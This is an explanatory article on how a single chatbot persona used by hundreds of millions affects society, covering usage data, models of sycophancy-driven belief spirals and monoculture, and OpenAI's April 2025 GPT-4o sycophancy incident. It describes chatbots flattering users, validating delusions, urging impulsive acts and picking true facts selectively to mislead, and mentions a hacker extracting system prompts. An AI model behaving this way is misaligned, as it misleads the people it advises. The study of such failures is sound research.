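# How One AI Model's Personality Affects Society When Hundreds of Millions of People Use It

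## What a default persona is and how many people it reaches

A chatbot's default persona is the tone, manner and habits of judgement it shows when the user has changed no settings. It includes how long and formal the answers are, how readily the chatbot praises or contradicts the user, and which considerations it tends to raise when someone asks what to do. A handful of companies run the chatbots that most people use: OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Microsoft (Copilot), Meta (Meta AI) and Anthropic (Claude). One decision at one of these companies can therefore change how hundreds of millions of people receive advice.

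OpenAI calls a default persona a "default personality". *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a notice OpenAI published in April 2025, says that this personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust" ChatGPT, and that a single default cannot suit everyone. The wider question is how changing a default persona affects people's beliefs, decisions, relationships and language.

### How a developer shapes a persona

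A chatbot uses a language model to produce text. The model first learns from a very large body of writing. At that stage it can continue a legal contract or an online argument, but it has no consistent manner. Its manner comes mostly from post-training, in which a developer shapes the model's behaviour as an assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It first trains the model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. If those answers are brief and frank, the model's answers become briefer and franker. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores each one, and an update makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI uses many of these scores, called reward signals, to measure whether an answer is correct,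 helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for its models), and whether users like it. To measure whether users like an answer, the company can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it.

The weight of each signal matters as much as the signal itself. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a frank answer scores 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for nine tenths of the total score, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.60, and training will favour flattery even though nobody intended it. OpenAI suspects that something similar contributed to its faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the main one.

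User approval is only one possible source of scores. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes using one copy of Claude to grade another copy's answers against a document that sets out how Claude should behave.

The other main tool is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and that the user normally does not see. The developer can edit it without retraining the model. When OpenAI wanted to tone down the April 2025 update, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the earlier model on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

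Personas change often. For example, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between May 2024 and early May 2025 that focused on personality and helpfulness. Each update could combine many small adjustments that staff had tested separately. The resulting persona is partly designed and partly a by-product. It can also vary from user to user because ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI has seen cases where that memory made flattery worse.

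### Tone, warmth, sycophancy and slant

People often use "personality" to mean several features of a chatbot that can have different effects. Suppose a user writes, "My town may close its main street to cars. Here is my letter to the local paper in favour. Is it good?" The letter is clear, but it quotes a traffic figure without a source.

| Feature | Meaning | An answer that shows it |
|---|---|---|
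| Tone | The style of the wording, such as its length, formality or humour | "Clear argument. Add a source for the traffic figure." |
| Warmth | A manner that leads users to infer friendliness and good intent | "It's good that you're speaking up for your town, and your argument comes across well. I'd add a source for the traffic figure, so nobody can wave it away." |
| Sycophancy | Agreement, validation or praise beyond what the facts or merits warrant | "This is a brilliant letter and you're completely right. Send it exactly as it is." |
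| Slant | A consistent lean toward one side of a contested question | "Clear argument. Add a source for the traffic figure. I'd also think again about your position, because the shopkeepers who oppose the closure have the better case." |

The curt answer and the warm answer give the same advice, but the sycophantic answer leaves out the one correction the writer needed. An answer can therefore be warm without being sycophantic, although training a model to be warm may also make it sycophantic.

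Sending the chatbot a letter from the other side can help tell sycophancy from slant. A sycophantic chatbot will praise the shopkeepers' letter just as highly, while a slanted one will keep siding with the shopkeepers whoever is writing. Establishing a slant takes many answers, since a single one might be chance. Across a whole town, sycophancy could leave neighbours on both sides surer of what they already thought, whereas a slant would push them all in one direction.

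Anthropic's researchers measured sycophancy with an automated grader that checks whether Claude is willing to push back, holds its position when a user challenges it, gives praise in proportion to merit, and speaks frankly regardless of what the user wants to hear. One of their examples of failure is a chatbot telling a user that their partner is "definitely gaslighting" them after hearing only one side of the story.

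### How many people use chatbots, and for what

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. By late February 2026 it had 900 million, and on 31 July OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, CTV News reported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 September that 1.2 billion people used it each week (live coverage by Rocha, 2026, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*). OpenAI's summary of that day's event, *DevDay 2026 の振り返り* (2026), also gives a total of 1.2 billion users. The weekly number was still about 1.2 billion in early December (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

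People seem to spend far more time on ChatGPT than on any other chatbot. When ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said people spent four times as much time on it as on all other AI apps combined. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) notes that several rivals also report user bases in the hundreds of millions.

These are the companies' own counts, and a weekly count treats someone who asked one question the same as someone who uses the chatbot every hour. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026*. About a quarter used chatbots daily, another quarter used them less often, and about half did not use them at all. Among people aged 65 and over, roughly three quarters never used them. Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found that 44% of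 all US adults used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok (from Elon Musk's xAI), 6% Claude and 3% Character.ai.

How much of this use is personal advice depends on how broadly one defines it. Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* reports that an OpenAI study of messages up to mid-2025 classed 28.3% of ChatGPT use as "practical guidance", the largest category, and only 1.9% as relationship advice. Practical guidance ranges from workout tips to help with schoolwork, and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives tutoring alone as roughly 10% of all messages. At 1.9% of 2.5 billion daily messages, relationship advice still accounts for nearly 50 million messages a day.

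The pattern seems to have held since. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that in August 2026 practical guidance was still among the leading uses of ChatGPT, and that outside work people mostly used it for "asking" rather than for producing something. "Asking" includes far more than advice, because OpenAI counts any request for information or clarification (*Signals individual data*, 2026).

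Anthropic used a narrower definition, counting only conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives. It sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000, and roughly 6% of those met the definition. Health and wellness made up 27% of the conversations that met it, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

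Counting people instead of conversations gives higher figures. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in ten US adults say they use chatbots for emotional support. The share is one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. Good Morning America reports that in the same survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice and 49% said they used chatbots at all, so about two in five chatbot users have asked for medical advice. Advice can make up a small share of conversations but still reach a large share of users, because most people do not face a hard decision every day.

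### How a persona differs from a newspaper or a teacher

Newspapers and teachers also influence what many people think. But anyone can read a newspaper, and rival papers or the people it criticises can respond in public. Only the user normally reads a chatbot conversation, so someone who gets undeserved praise can't easily find out that a million other people got the same praise that morning. This privacy also makes research harder. Anthropic's team relied on an automated grader to sort conversations, and checked by hand only a small subset that users had given permission to review.

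A chatbot also responds to what the user tells it, so unlike an editorial, it may change its advice when someone objects. In Anthropic's sample, users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and in 15% on average in the other areas. Whether the chatbot then gives way or holds firm is part of its persona. Teachers also respond to their pupils, but a teacher has one class at a time, and the pupils will have a different teacher next year.

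A default persona can also change quickly and without notice. OpenAI released the April 2025 update over two days and did not announce it, because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. By contrast, a newspaper that changed its political line overnight would have to do so in print, where everyone could see it. OpenAI has since promised to tell users about even subtle changes.

### What limits a persona's influence

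Many people use more than one chatbot. Pew's figures for the seven brands add up to 116% of US adults, although only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user uses at least two. This weakens each persona's influence, but only as far as the personas differ. If two chatbots flatter in the same way, asking both does little to correct for the flattery.

Users can also change the persona. In April 2025, ChatGPT already accepted custom instructions, and OpenAI said it would add preset personalities that users could choose instead of the default.

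People also don't simply do what a chatbot suggests. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a measurably sycophantic chatbot still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Their explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it, much as an employer discounts the praise in a reference letter, while still learning from the facts and arguments that come with it. This is reassuring about flattery that people are used to, but an unannounced update could make a chatbot more sycophantic than users expect. On the same account, they would then discount the flattery too little, at least until they adjusted.

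Most people have other advisers as well. In Anthropic's sample, 22% mentioned seeking support elsewhere, from family, friends, professionals or digital sources. The true share is probably higher, since people may not mention talking to a friend. But some users told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, so they have fewer other sources of advice to compare with the persona's.

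### Routes from a persona to society

A persona could affect what people believe, what they decide, whom they turn to, and how they write and speak. Each of these effects requires somewhat different evidence.

The most obvious way a chatbot's personality could affect society is by changing what people believe. Gottfried and colleagues found that about four in ten US adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% get news from them. Slanted answers could shift these people's opinions, and sycophantic answers could harden the opinions they already hold. The most direct evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and then compare their views. Other experiments test the models themselves to see whether a developer who tries to change only the tone also changes the facts in the answers.

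Researchers can study how a chatbot affects decisions by comparing people who consulted one with people who did not. These experiments tend to involve modest choices, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to serious ones such as divorce. Conversation logs include serious decisions but don't record what happens after the conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledges that its transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead.

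Warmth matters most when people choose whom to turn to. A friendly chatbot might draw someone away from friends, or it might help a shy person rehearse a difficult conversation. US adults most commonly say that chatbots neither help nor hurt their relationships, but self-reports are weak evidence because people may not notice slow changes in their habits. Trials that follow the same users for several weeks provide better evidence, and clinical reports add rare, severe cases that a trial would probably miss.

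A persona can also affect society through language, though less dramatically. According to United Nations University, writing accounts for 24% of ChatGPT use, and much of that is editing messages and other communications. If millions of people accept similar suggestions, they could come to write, speak or think more alike, an effect called homogenisation. Researchers can look for this by comparing large collections of text and recorded speech from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But any change is hard to trace to one persona because several chatbots spread during the same years.

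Developers' incident reports can provide evidence about any of these routes. They describe what happened when a persona changed for everyone at once, which no outside researcher could arrange, but the developer chooses what to publish. Theory is useful because an effect too small to notice in one person may still matter when a billion people consult the same adviser. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out when such effects add up and when they cancel.

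## What theory predicts when one adviser speaks to everyone

When many people judge a question independently, their mistakes tend to cancel. One person overestimates the cost of a new bridge, another underestimates it, and the average is close to the true cost. If they all consult the same adviser, they also pick up that adviser's mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares, no matter how many people take part.

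### Shared errors

Suppose each of n people makes an error with variance σ², where σ is the standard deviation, or roughly the size of a typical error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if everyone makes the same one. The variance of their average error is then:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As the crowd grows, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero, but ρ stays the same. Suppose a million people each make an estimate, with σ = 1. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 0.001. If ρ is only 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.22, more than 200 times as large. Such a weak correlation would be hard to notice between two friends, but it makes the average of a million estimates no more accurate than the average of 20 independent ones.

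A common adviser raises ρ because everyone's error now includes some of the adviser's error. Suppose a chatbot is as accurate as a typical person, and everyone gives it 20% of the weight in their judgement. Each person's typical error falls from 1 to about 0.82, because the chatbot's errors and their own partly cancel. But everyone now shares a fifth of the chatbot's error, so ρ rises from 0 to about 0.06, and the typical error of the crowd's average rises from 0.001 to 0.2 even though each person has become more accurate.

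People's judgements are never fully independent, since they read the same newspapers and hear the same rumours. A chatbot that corrected a rumour could lower ρ, the correlation between their errors. Its answers also vary with the user and the wording of the question, and only the part of its error that reaches everyone fails to average out. The average matters most where a society pools its judgements, as in elections and markets. It matters less for individual choices such as picking a mortgage, where a neighbour's opposite mistake does nothing to offset one's own.

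A slant in the adviser's answers pushes everyone the same way, so the average opinion moves by the full push. Sycophancy pushes people further toward the side they already favor. In an evenly split town, those pushes cancel in the average, even if the two camps move apart. In a town split 60 to 40, the average moves by only a fifth of the push.

### Small shifts across a billion people

How much a small shift matters to a society depends on how many people are close to the point where they would act differently. Suppose an attitude follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a chatbot moves everyone by 0.02 standard deviations in the same direction. The effect depends on where the threshold for acting lies:

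| Threshold | People already past it, per billion | Extra people after the shift | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the median | 500 million | about 8 million | 1.6% |
| Three standard deviations above the average | 1.35 million | about 90,000 | 6.8% |

The median threshold is like the one in a very close referendum, where 8 million people per billion is 0.8 percentage points. The distant threshold is like the one for a rare and drastic act, such as giving up a prescribed medicine. Far fewer people cross the distant threshold, but their number grows by a larger proportion.

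This calculation assumes that everyone uses the chatbot and that it shifts their attitudes permanently and by the same amount. In practice, many people don't use chatbots, effects can fade, and other advisers may push the other way. The bell curve is also least reliable at its extremes, where real attitudes may be much more or less common than it implies.

The result also changes if the chatbot affects some people more than others. If it moves one person in 50 by a whole standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest, the average shift is still 0.02. About 6.8 million people per billion cross the median, slightly fewer than before, but about 430,000 cross the distant threshold. An experiment that reports only an average effect therefore can't show how many people reach an extreme. Sycophancy might not move the average at all, but if it widened the spread of attitudes by 2%, about 285,000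 more people per billion would fall beyond three standard deviations at each end.

### Evidence chosen to please

These calculations take the shift as given. Other models try to explain why flattering advice would change a belief in the first place.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, imagine a user who reasons perfectly but is wrong about where the chatbot's examples come from. The user has several possible explanations for something and tells the chatbot one of them, chosen with a probability that matches their confidence in it. The sycophantic chatbot responds with an example of what the world would look like if that explanation were true, whereas an unbiased chatbot would give an example of how the world actually works. The user then treats the example as an independent observation and updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard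 formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose a user is 70% sure of explanation A and 30% sure of explanation B. One kind of example appears 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. Since the chatbot follows whichever explanation the user names, it provides that example with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it does, the user's confidence in A rises to about 90%; if it doesn't, that confidence falls to about 37%. Across many such users, average confidence in A is still 70%, so the group has learned nothing. But if the conversations continue, almost everyone ends up certain, with about 70% of users certain of A and 30% certain of B, whichever is true.

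To test the idea, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. They asked 557 people recruited online to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was only that all three numbers were even, though a natural guess is "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, stated their guess and rated its likelihood from 0 to 100. The first sequence was 2-4-6, and a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied the rest, with different instructions for each of five groups.

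When the chatbot gave random even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When it had no special instructions about which sequences to choose, only 5.9% did. Confidence rose by 5.4 points on average with this default chatbot and fell by 56.8 points among those who saw random sequences. A chatbot instructed to confirm each guess had much the same effect as the default one, with 8.4% of participants finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points.

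The result for the default chatbot is the most worrying, because nobody had told it to agree. Compliments don't seem to explain the result, since 11.8% of participants found the rule when the chatbot was told to validate them enthusiastically. The choice of examples probably mattered more. Most people who saw random numbers still never found the rule, so unbiased evidence did more to create doubt than to produce the right answer. More people in that group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16.1%, against 1.8% in the confirming group), but too few to account for the gap in confidence.

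The strongest objection is that participants had almost no other information to use in solving the puzzle. They couldn't test a sequence of their own or ask a friend, and a wrong guess mattered little to them. Three rounds of a number game can show that the mechanism exists, but not how strongly it affects someone's politics or marriage.

### How a conversation can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

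1. The user states an opinion, choosing yes or no in proportion to their current confidence.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial answer picks a fact at random. A sycophantic answer gives whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

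The user starts undecided and the conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues call it a "catastrophic" spiral if the user ever becomes 99% confident of the false answer. They ran 10,000 conversations for each percentage of sycophantic answers they tested.

A user who believes the chatbot is impartial raises or lowers their odds on a false claim by a factor of 1.5 after each report. They reach 99% confidence in the claim once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by 12. An impartial chatbot produces that surplus in fewer than 1% of conversations. A chatbot that always flatters produces it in half of them, because the user's first opinion determines which belief it reinforces. Even when only a tenth of the answers were sycophantic, these spirals into false belief were measurably more common than with an impartial chatbot. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate that 50% to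 70% of leading models' answers are sycophantic.

Preventing the chatbot from inventing facts helps, but doesn't solve the problem. If the user holds the false view, only 40% of the facts support it, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of any two facts will. A chatbot that always picks the more pleasing fact can therefore say only true things and still mislead more often than it informs. With ten facts to choose from, it could almost always find one that supported the user's view.

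Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often from its answers. Spirals are much rarer for this user, but they are still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of the answers are sycophantic. Above 50%, the sycophancy is frequent enough for the user to detect. For such users, a chatbot that selects true facts is more dangerous than one that invents facts, because selection is harder to detect.

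The "ideal Bayesians" in the title differ in what they know about the chatbot. The unsuspecting user reasons perfectly from a false premise about it. The informed user correctly understands how it works. For that user, probability theory implies that at most about 1 conversation in 99 can bring the user to 99% confidence in the falsehood, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. That is rare for an individual but could still affect many people. Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman's remark that "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

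A more serious objection is that the simulated user has no other source of information. Suppose the user firmly holds the false view and the chatbot always selects the more pleasing true fact. In 100 rounds, it gives 64 facts that support the false view and 36 that support the correct one, a surplus of 28 for the false view. One independent fact per round would add a surplus of 20 for the correct view, which would slow the spiral, and two per round would reverse it. In this model, the danger is therefore greatest for people who talk to a chatbot at length and to few other people. The percentages depend on invented settings and aren't forecasts for actual users.

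### When users expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann turn their explanation of why flattering advice still brought people closer together into a mathematical model. Two users begin with different estimates of some unknown quantity. The chatbot has its own noisy but honest estimate and adds an amount, β, in the direction each user leans. Users don't know the exact amount but know what to expect on average, so they subtract the expected amount, β̄, and combine the rest with their own view. The gap between the two users changes by:

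w × [2(β − β̄) − initial gap]

Here w is the weight that users give to the corrected advice. Suppose two users start at +1 and −1, the chatbot's honest estimate is 0, and w is one half. If the chatbot shifts its answer by 0.6 toward each user's view and both users expect this, they subtract the 0.6 and move halfway to the honest estimate. The gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1. If an update raises the flattery to 1.0 before users notice, the gap shrinks only to 1.4. It would grow only if the flattery exceeded what users expected by more than 1, half the initial gap.

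The less certain users are about how much the chatbot flatters, the less weight they give to anything it tells them. A developer who often changes the persona might therefore make even the chatbot's honest advice less useful.

The theoretical model's obvious weakness is that it assumes users know the average amount of flattery, when people rarely find out which praise they deserved. It also treats flattery as a fixed amount added to an honest answer, which users can subtract if they can predict it. But a chatbot can also flatter by leaving out facts, and users can't easily reconstruct those.

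The models disagree mainly because they assume different things about whether users know that the advice depends on what they have said:

| Model | What the chatbot provides | What the user assumes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batista and Griffiths | Examples that fit the user's guess | The examples are independent | More certainty, no progress toward truth |
| Chandra and colleagues, unsuspecting user | A mix of impartial and flattering reports | Every report is impartial | Frequent spirals if flattery is common |
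| Chandra and colleagues, informed user | The same mix | Some reports may be flattery | Rare spirals |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An honest estimate plus flattery | A correct average amount of flattery | Opposite views move closer |

Awareness is only part of the explanation. In the numerical example above, users who expected no flattery would still move closer together, from a gap of 2 to a gap of 1.6, because both hear the same honest estimate along with the flattery. Batista and Griffiths's model has no such estimate, so a user who saw through that chatbot could avoid being fooled but would still learn nothing from it. To predict a real persona's effect, researchers need to know how much independent information its answers contain and how much users trust them. A developer who removed the compliments but left the selective evidence could even make matters worse, because users would lose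 their cue to be sceptical.

### Algorithmic monoculture

The harms described so far come from biased or flattering advice. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) shows that a shared adviser can make a group worse off even when the adviser is unbiased and more accurate than the alternatives.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice, unless the first firm has already hired that person. The second firm therefore has a chance to find a good candidate whom the first firm's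 list underrated.

The result needs two conditions:

- **A fresh opinion is worth having.** When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list.
- **A weaker rival leaves better candidates behind.** The second firm does better, on average, if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer to use whatever its rival does, even though both firms would do better if neither used it. The algorithm can be only moderately more accurate than the humans, because a large enough advantage would outweigh the loss of independent judgement.

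The loss can be small. In one example with three candidates, the firms' combined result was about 4% worse with the shared algorithm. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Some standard models of ranking errors produce no loss, and in a few cases firms do better by sharing a ranking.

The strongest objection comes from Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026); Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, they prove that when every firm chooses its own best source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable, however many firms and sources there are. If other firms have already taken at least half of the value of the best possible hires, it still counts toward the total. If at least half is still available, firms could get it by switching advisers, so their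 current choices must already serve them at least as well.

A limit of one half allows a large loss but rules out a total one. The limit holds only if no candidate has negative value and each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. Systematic bias can violate the second condition, and the guarantee then weakens in proportion to the bias. A biased adviser could therefore do more damage than an unbiased one that everyone uses.

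The hiring result applies most directly to chatbot users who compete for something scarce, such as the same flats or jobs. But a million people can follow the same good advice about treating a cold without getting in each other's way. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that a "monoculture of advice" is possible but not inevitable in personal matters too. It depends, among other things, on how similar different companies' models are, how much they adapt to each user, and how often people act on what they read. They add that AI could increase variety by introducing people to options they would never have considered.

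The evidence on whether models are becoming more alike is mixed. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) compared models from different companies on a test that asks for original uses of everyday objects. The average distance in meaning between their answers, where 0 means identical, fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years. It fell much less on a broader set of open-ended questions, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) looked at factual claims and found that their variety was generally increasing, especially when models could look up documents. These results are compatible, since a model could learn more facts while its ideas became more conventional. Neither paper measured effects on the people who use the models.

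### Models that learn from people they have influenced

A chatbot could also be trained on text by people it has already influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that models absorb people's beliefs, repeat them to users with added authority, and then learn from those users again. Over time, a population could settle on false beliefs that new evidence can barely change. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a similar loop for language and reasoning. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that filtering machine-written text out of the training data wouldn't break this loop, because the chatbot may already have influenced the people who wrote the rest.

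In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone makes a noisy measurement. The chatbot combines the people's estimates, and each person then updates on the chatbot's answer. People mistakenly treat this answer as independent evidence, when it already contains their own earlier opinions. They count those opinions twice and report the result with more confidence, which the chatbot then passes on to everyone else.

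Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives the chatbot's. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is greater than 1, the group becomes confident of a false answer. New measurements add evidence at a steady rate, but repeated opinions multiply each round, so early errors grow faster than later evidence can correct them. With 100 people, the group settles on a false answer if both weights are just above 0.1.

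If λ₁ stays the same as the group grows, the condition looks almost impossible to avoid with a billion users. However, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to trust each member of a larger group less. If a chatbot gave its users a fixed total weight, for example by averaging their views, each person's share would shrink as the number of users grew, and a billion users would be no more prone to lock-in than a hundred. Fact-checking and other outside evidence could also weaken the loop.

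Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had them repeatedly consult an "authority" that summarised their own views. On all four topics the group converged on an extreme position. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence, so the simulation mainly illustrates the theory.

Their data from real users come from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in the messages of 167,062 users. Variety declined over time among GPT-4 users but increased among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model. They also followed the most active 1% of users, using six measures of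 variety. All six pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

The main objection to this evidence is that WildChat's users may be unusual. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) compared WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that WildChat had far more heavy users and many automated requests. Overall behavior on Copilot changed over six months, mostly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Individuals kept much the same habits. A drop in variety on WildChat could therefore partly reflect a change in who was using the site, although the analysis of individual users reduces that problem. The study measured what people used the chatbot for and how they wrote to it, so its results don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed.

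Another difficulty is that a new version's different abilities or manner can change what people ask about, so variety could fall on the day of the switch without any loop through the training data. Qiu and colleagues suggest that developers run randomised trials to separate these explanations. Outside researchers could run their own with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users but not others.

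## Incident reports: persona changes that reached the whole user base

OpenAI and xAI have published explanations of several persona changes that went wrong. These incident reports describe training and internal tests that outsiders never see, but the companies had an interest in how the incidents were portrayed.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's default persona more intuitive and useful across different tasks. At the time, it mentioned only memory, science and maths skills, and steering conversations toward "productive results", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). Users had no reason to expect more praise from that description.

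| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began releasing the update. |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completed the release. |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitored usage and feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as intended. |
| Late Sunday night | OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. |
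| Tuesday 29 April | OpenAI published a short explanation. |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI published a longer one. |

In *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) described asking ChatGPT for feedback on an outline and getting words like "amazing" and "absolutely pivotal." Goldman enjoyed the praise at first, then began to wonder whether ChatGPT would ever call an idea second-rate.

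OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports of ChatGPT supporting delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI did not say in either of its explanations how many people received such answers or what they did next.

A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the fix. According to Goldman, the old prompt instructed the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Goldman that an instruction like that might only teach a model to avoid flattery that people would notice.

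OpenAI traced the problem mainly to training, where it had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. Some were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

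The invented scores from the earlier example show how such changes can add up. The frank answer scored 0.8 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and the flattering answer scored 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose accuracy starts with 90% of the weight, and two separate changes each move 10 percentage points from accuracy to approval. After either change alone, the frank answer still wins, by 0.72 to 0.66. After both, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68. A developer who tested each change separately would have seen the frank answer win both times.

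OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because OpenAI did not publish the actual weights or say whether it had retrained the model without each change to see which ones mattered.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its skills and behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users, but flattery can harm people asking for ordinary advice.

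The A/B test also looked good, since the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but this was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people use the chatbot. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on ratings of the same kind, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked as designed. A short test can also end before users tire of the praise. OpenAI later said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

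OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a long time talking to each new version, came closer to spotting the problem. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good test results and favourable user reactions, and decided to launch. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good.

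A *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees makes the decision look less like an oversight. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model but was overruled when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back, according to the investigation, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. OpenAI's account emphasises that users liked the model. Both accounts could be true, but people can return to a chatbot often without getting better advice from it.

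The problem may also have begun before the April update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when Sam Altman and other company leaders were receiving emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the earlier version was already too flattering for some users, rolling back to it didn't fully solve their problem.

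Users' memories don't establish when the model's personality changed. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes one user who remembered the April release as objective and the versions after May as overly agreeable, almost the reverse of OpenAI's account.

### How goblins spread from one preset personality

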